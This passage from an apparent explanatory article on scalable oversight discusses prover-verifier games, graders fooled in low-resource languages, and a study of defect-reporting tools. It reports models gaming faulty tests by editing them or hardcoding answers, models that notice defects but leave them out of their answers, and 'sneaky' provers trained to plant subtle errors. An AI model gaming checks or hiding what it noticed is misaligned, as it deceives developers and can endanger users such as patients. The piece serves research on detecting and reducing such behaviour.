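However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a drop in accuracy known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of about 60% and 80%, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

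The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, until a solution might contain one wrong equation among otherwise sound steps. Contractors got worse at catching them, though this result comes from a pilot study that may have been flawed. A developer could use such a model to produce plausible errors for testing a grader, but would need to keep it away from users.

The method worked with verifiers that had about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over successive rounds. The method also requires a known answer to every training problem.

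Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss of accuracy by training one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solutions were right 57.0% of the time before rewriting and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. The single model could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain some of its low score. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

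In the pharmacy's case, the policy could add an English translation under each Tigrinya word. This would help if the assistant checked the translations against a dictionary. Otherwise, the policy could write "swallow" under the word for "chew" and earn the reward more easily than before.

Repeating a check doesn't solve this problem, because an assistant who doesn't know a verb will misread it every time. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the ideal case, in which a false claim that slips past each check with probability q survives T checks with probability at most q^T. If q is 1/2, at most one false claim in 16 would survive four checks. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees assumed independent rounds and a reliable verifier, whereas people can misjudge even a prescribed check.

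### Withholding reward

A grader could decline to score an output it can't understand, but the effect depends on how training treats the missing score. Suppose the assistant accepts three of eight labels, rejects two and can't judge the other three. If GRPO leaves out the unjudged labels, the accepted ones get an advantage of about +0.82 and the rejected ones −1.22. If the missing scores count as zero, the unjudged labels get −0.77, the same as the rejected ones. The policy would then learn to avoid whatever the assistant can't judge, like the policies that stopped naming the capitals of former states.

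Relying on graders to recognise their own limits is risky. OpenAI's contractors could decline to review code, but they declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

The pharmacy should therefore decide in advance which labels to exclude, using the tests it ran before training. If the assistant accepts wrong inhaler labels almost as often as right ones, the pharmacy can leave all inhaler labels out of training. It can't withhold reward for the verb alone, because GRPO gives one score to the whole label.

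Excluding inhaler labels doesn't help the assistant understand them. It stops training from directly rewarding errors in those labels, but the model can then get better at them only through what it learns from other labels. The pharmacy would still need a fluent pharmacist to check inhaler labels before patients use them.

### Limiting how far training goes

The pharmacy could also stop training early or penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Both limits are easy to add, but neither changes what the grader understands.

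In the DeepMind experiment, stopping the one-speaker run at the best point would have given 72.6% accuracy, only about two points below debate. But finding that point requires gold labels. Kirchner and colleagues likewise know of no principled way to decide when to stop before solutions become hard to read. The pharmacy could use a small audit by fluent pharmacists to choose the stopping point, but it would need separate labels to measure final accuracy.

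Limiting the number of training steps is safer than limiting the variety of prompts. When the DeepMind researchers trained the one-speaker policy on only a fifth of their problems, its reward rose faster, but its accuracy on new problems was worse. The policy's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics, perhaps because a policy can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many problems.

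Stopping early works best against tricks that take time to develop, and less well against errors the policy already makes often, such as a common wrong verb.

### Letting the policy report a faulty grader

The policy can sometimes detect a grading fault that its developer has missed. For example, the pharmacy's script rejects correct labels with numbers written as words. A policy that could report this would have an alternative to changing its translation or tampering with the script.

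Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this option with eight leading models and nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some runs included a tool for reporting defects, some included written rules against cheating, and some had both. A run counted as reward hacking if the model changed the tests or hardcoded an answer. Each condition had 360 runs.

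| What the model had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written rules | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written rules | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the rules, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the number of problems the models solved did not detectably change. The two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. One of them cheated more when it had only the tool or only the rules.

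The reports were also useful to the developer. Of 154 reports, 153 identified the actual defect. In runs where the tool was available, monitoring the models' visible reasoning and code comments identified the defect 38% of the time, and adding the reports raised this to 48%. Models often noticed something wrong without mentioning it in their answers. Across all runs, they raised a concern in their reasoning or comments 44% of the time, but in their submitted solutions only 12% of the time.

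However, every problem in the runs with the reporting tool had a real defect, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would report sound tests as broken. The prompts also told the models that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the tool may not account for the whole effect. Gomez also did not train the models.

OpenAI has proposed rewarding models during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. If every report earned a reward, a policy could learn to call difficult tasks broken, so the pharmacy should reward only confirmed reports. Fixing a confirmed fault improves the grader's understanding, but the policy won't report an error it doesn't detect, such as a wrong Tigrinya verb.

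### Repairs for each kind of material

When documents are long, debaters can find evidence that the judge has no time to look for. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with questions about long passages from which the judge saw only quotations. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on similar work, debaters could use certified quotations from stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so much of the benefit may come from finding evidence. Guan and Hou report in *When Debate Fails* that a related method had problems on long texts, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

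The table below suggests where to start with each kind of material. The evidence is most direct for code. None of these experiments tested the repairs on low-resource languages or specialist writing, so the suggestions for those are inferences from how the repairs work.

| Material | Help the grader understand | If the grader still can't judge it | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | A critic whose comments the grader can check in a dictionary, and fluent speakers for a sample | Leave out the types of text with the highest FPR | Errors of grammar or tone, and mistakes the critic shares with the policy |
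| Code | A critic whose claims become tests, and a way to report faulty tests | Leave out tasks with unreliable tests | Bugs spread across several files, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Specialist writing | A critic that cites sources, with an expert to settle disputes | Leave out questions that need an expert, or stop early using an expert's audit | False claims that both the critic and the sources miss |
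| Long documents | Debate with verified quotations, or a critic that points to conflicting pages | Reward only the sections that someone has checked | Omissions, and errors that depend on the whole document |
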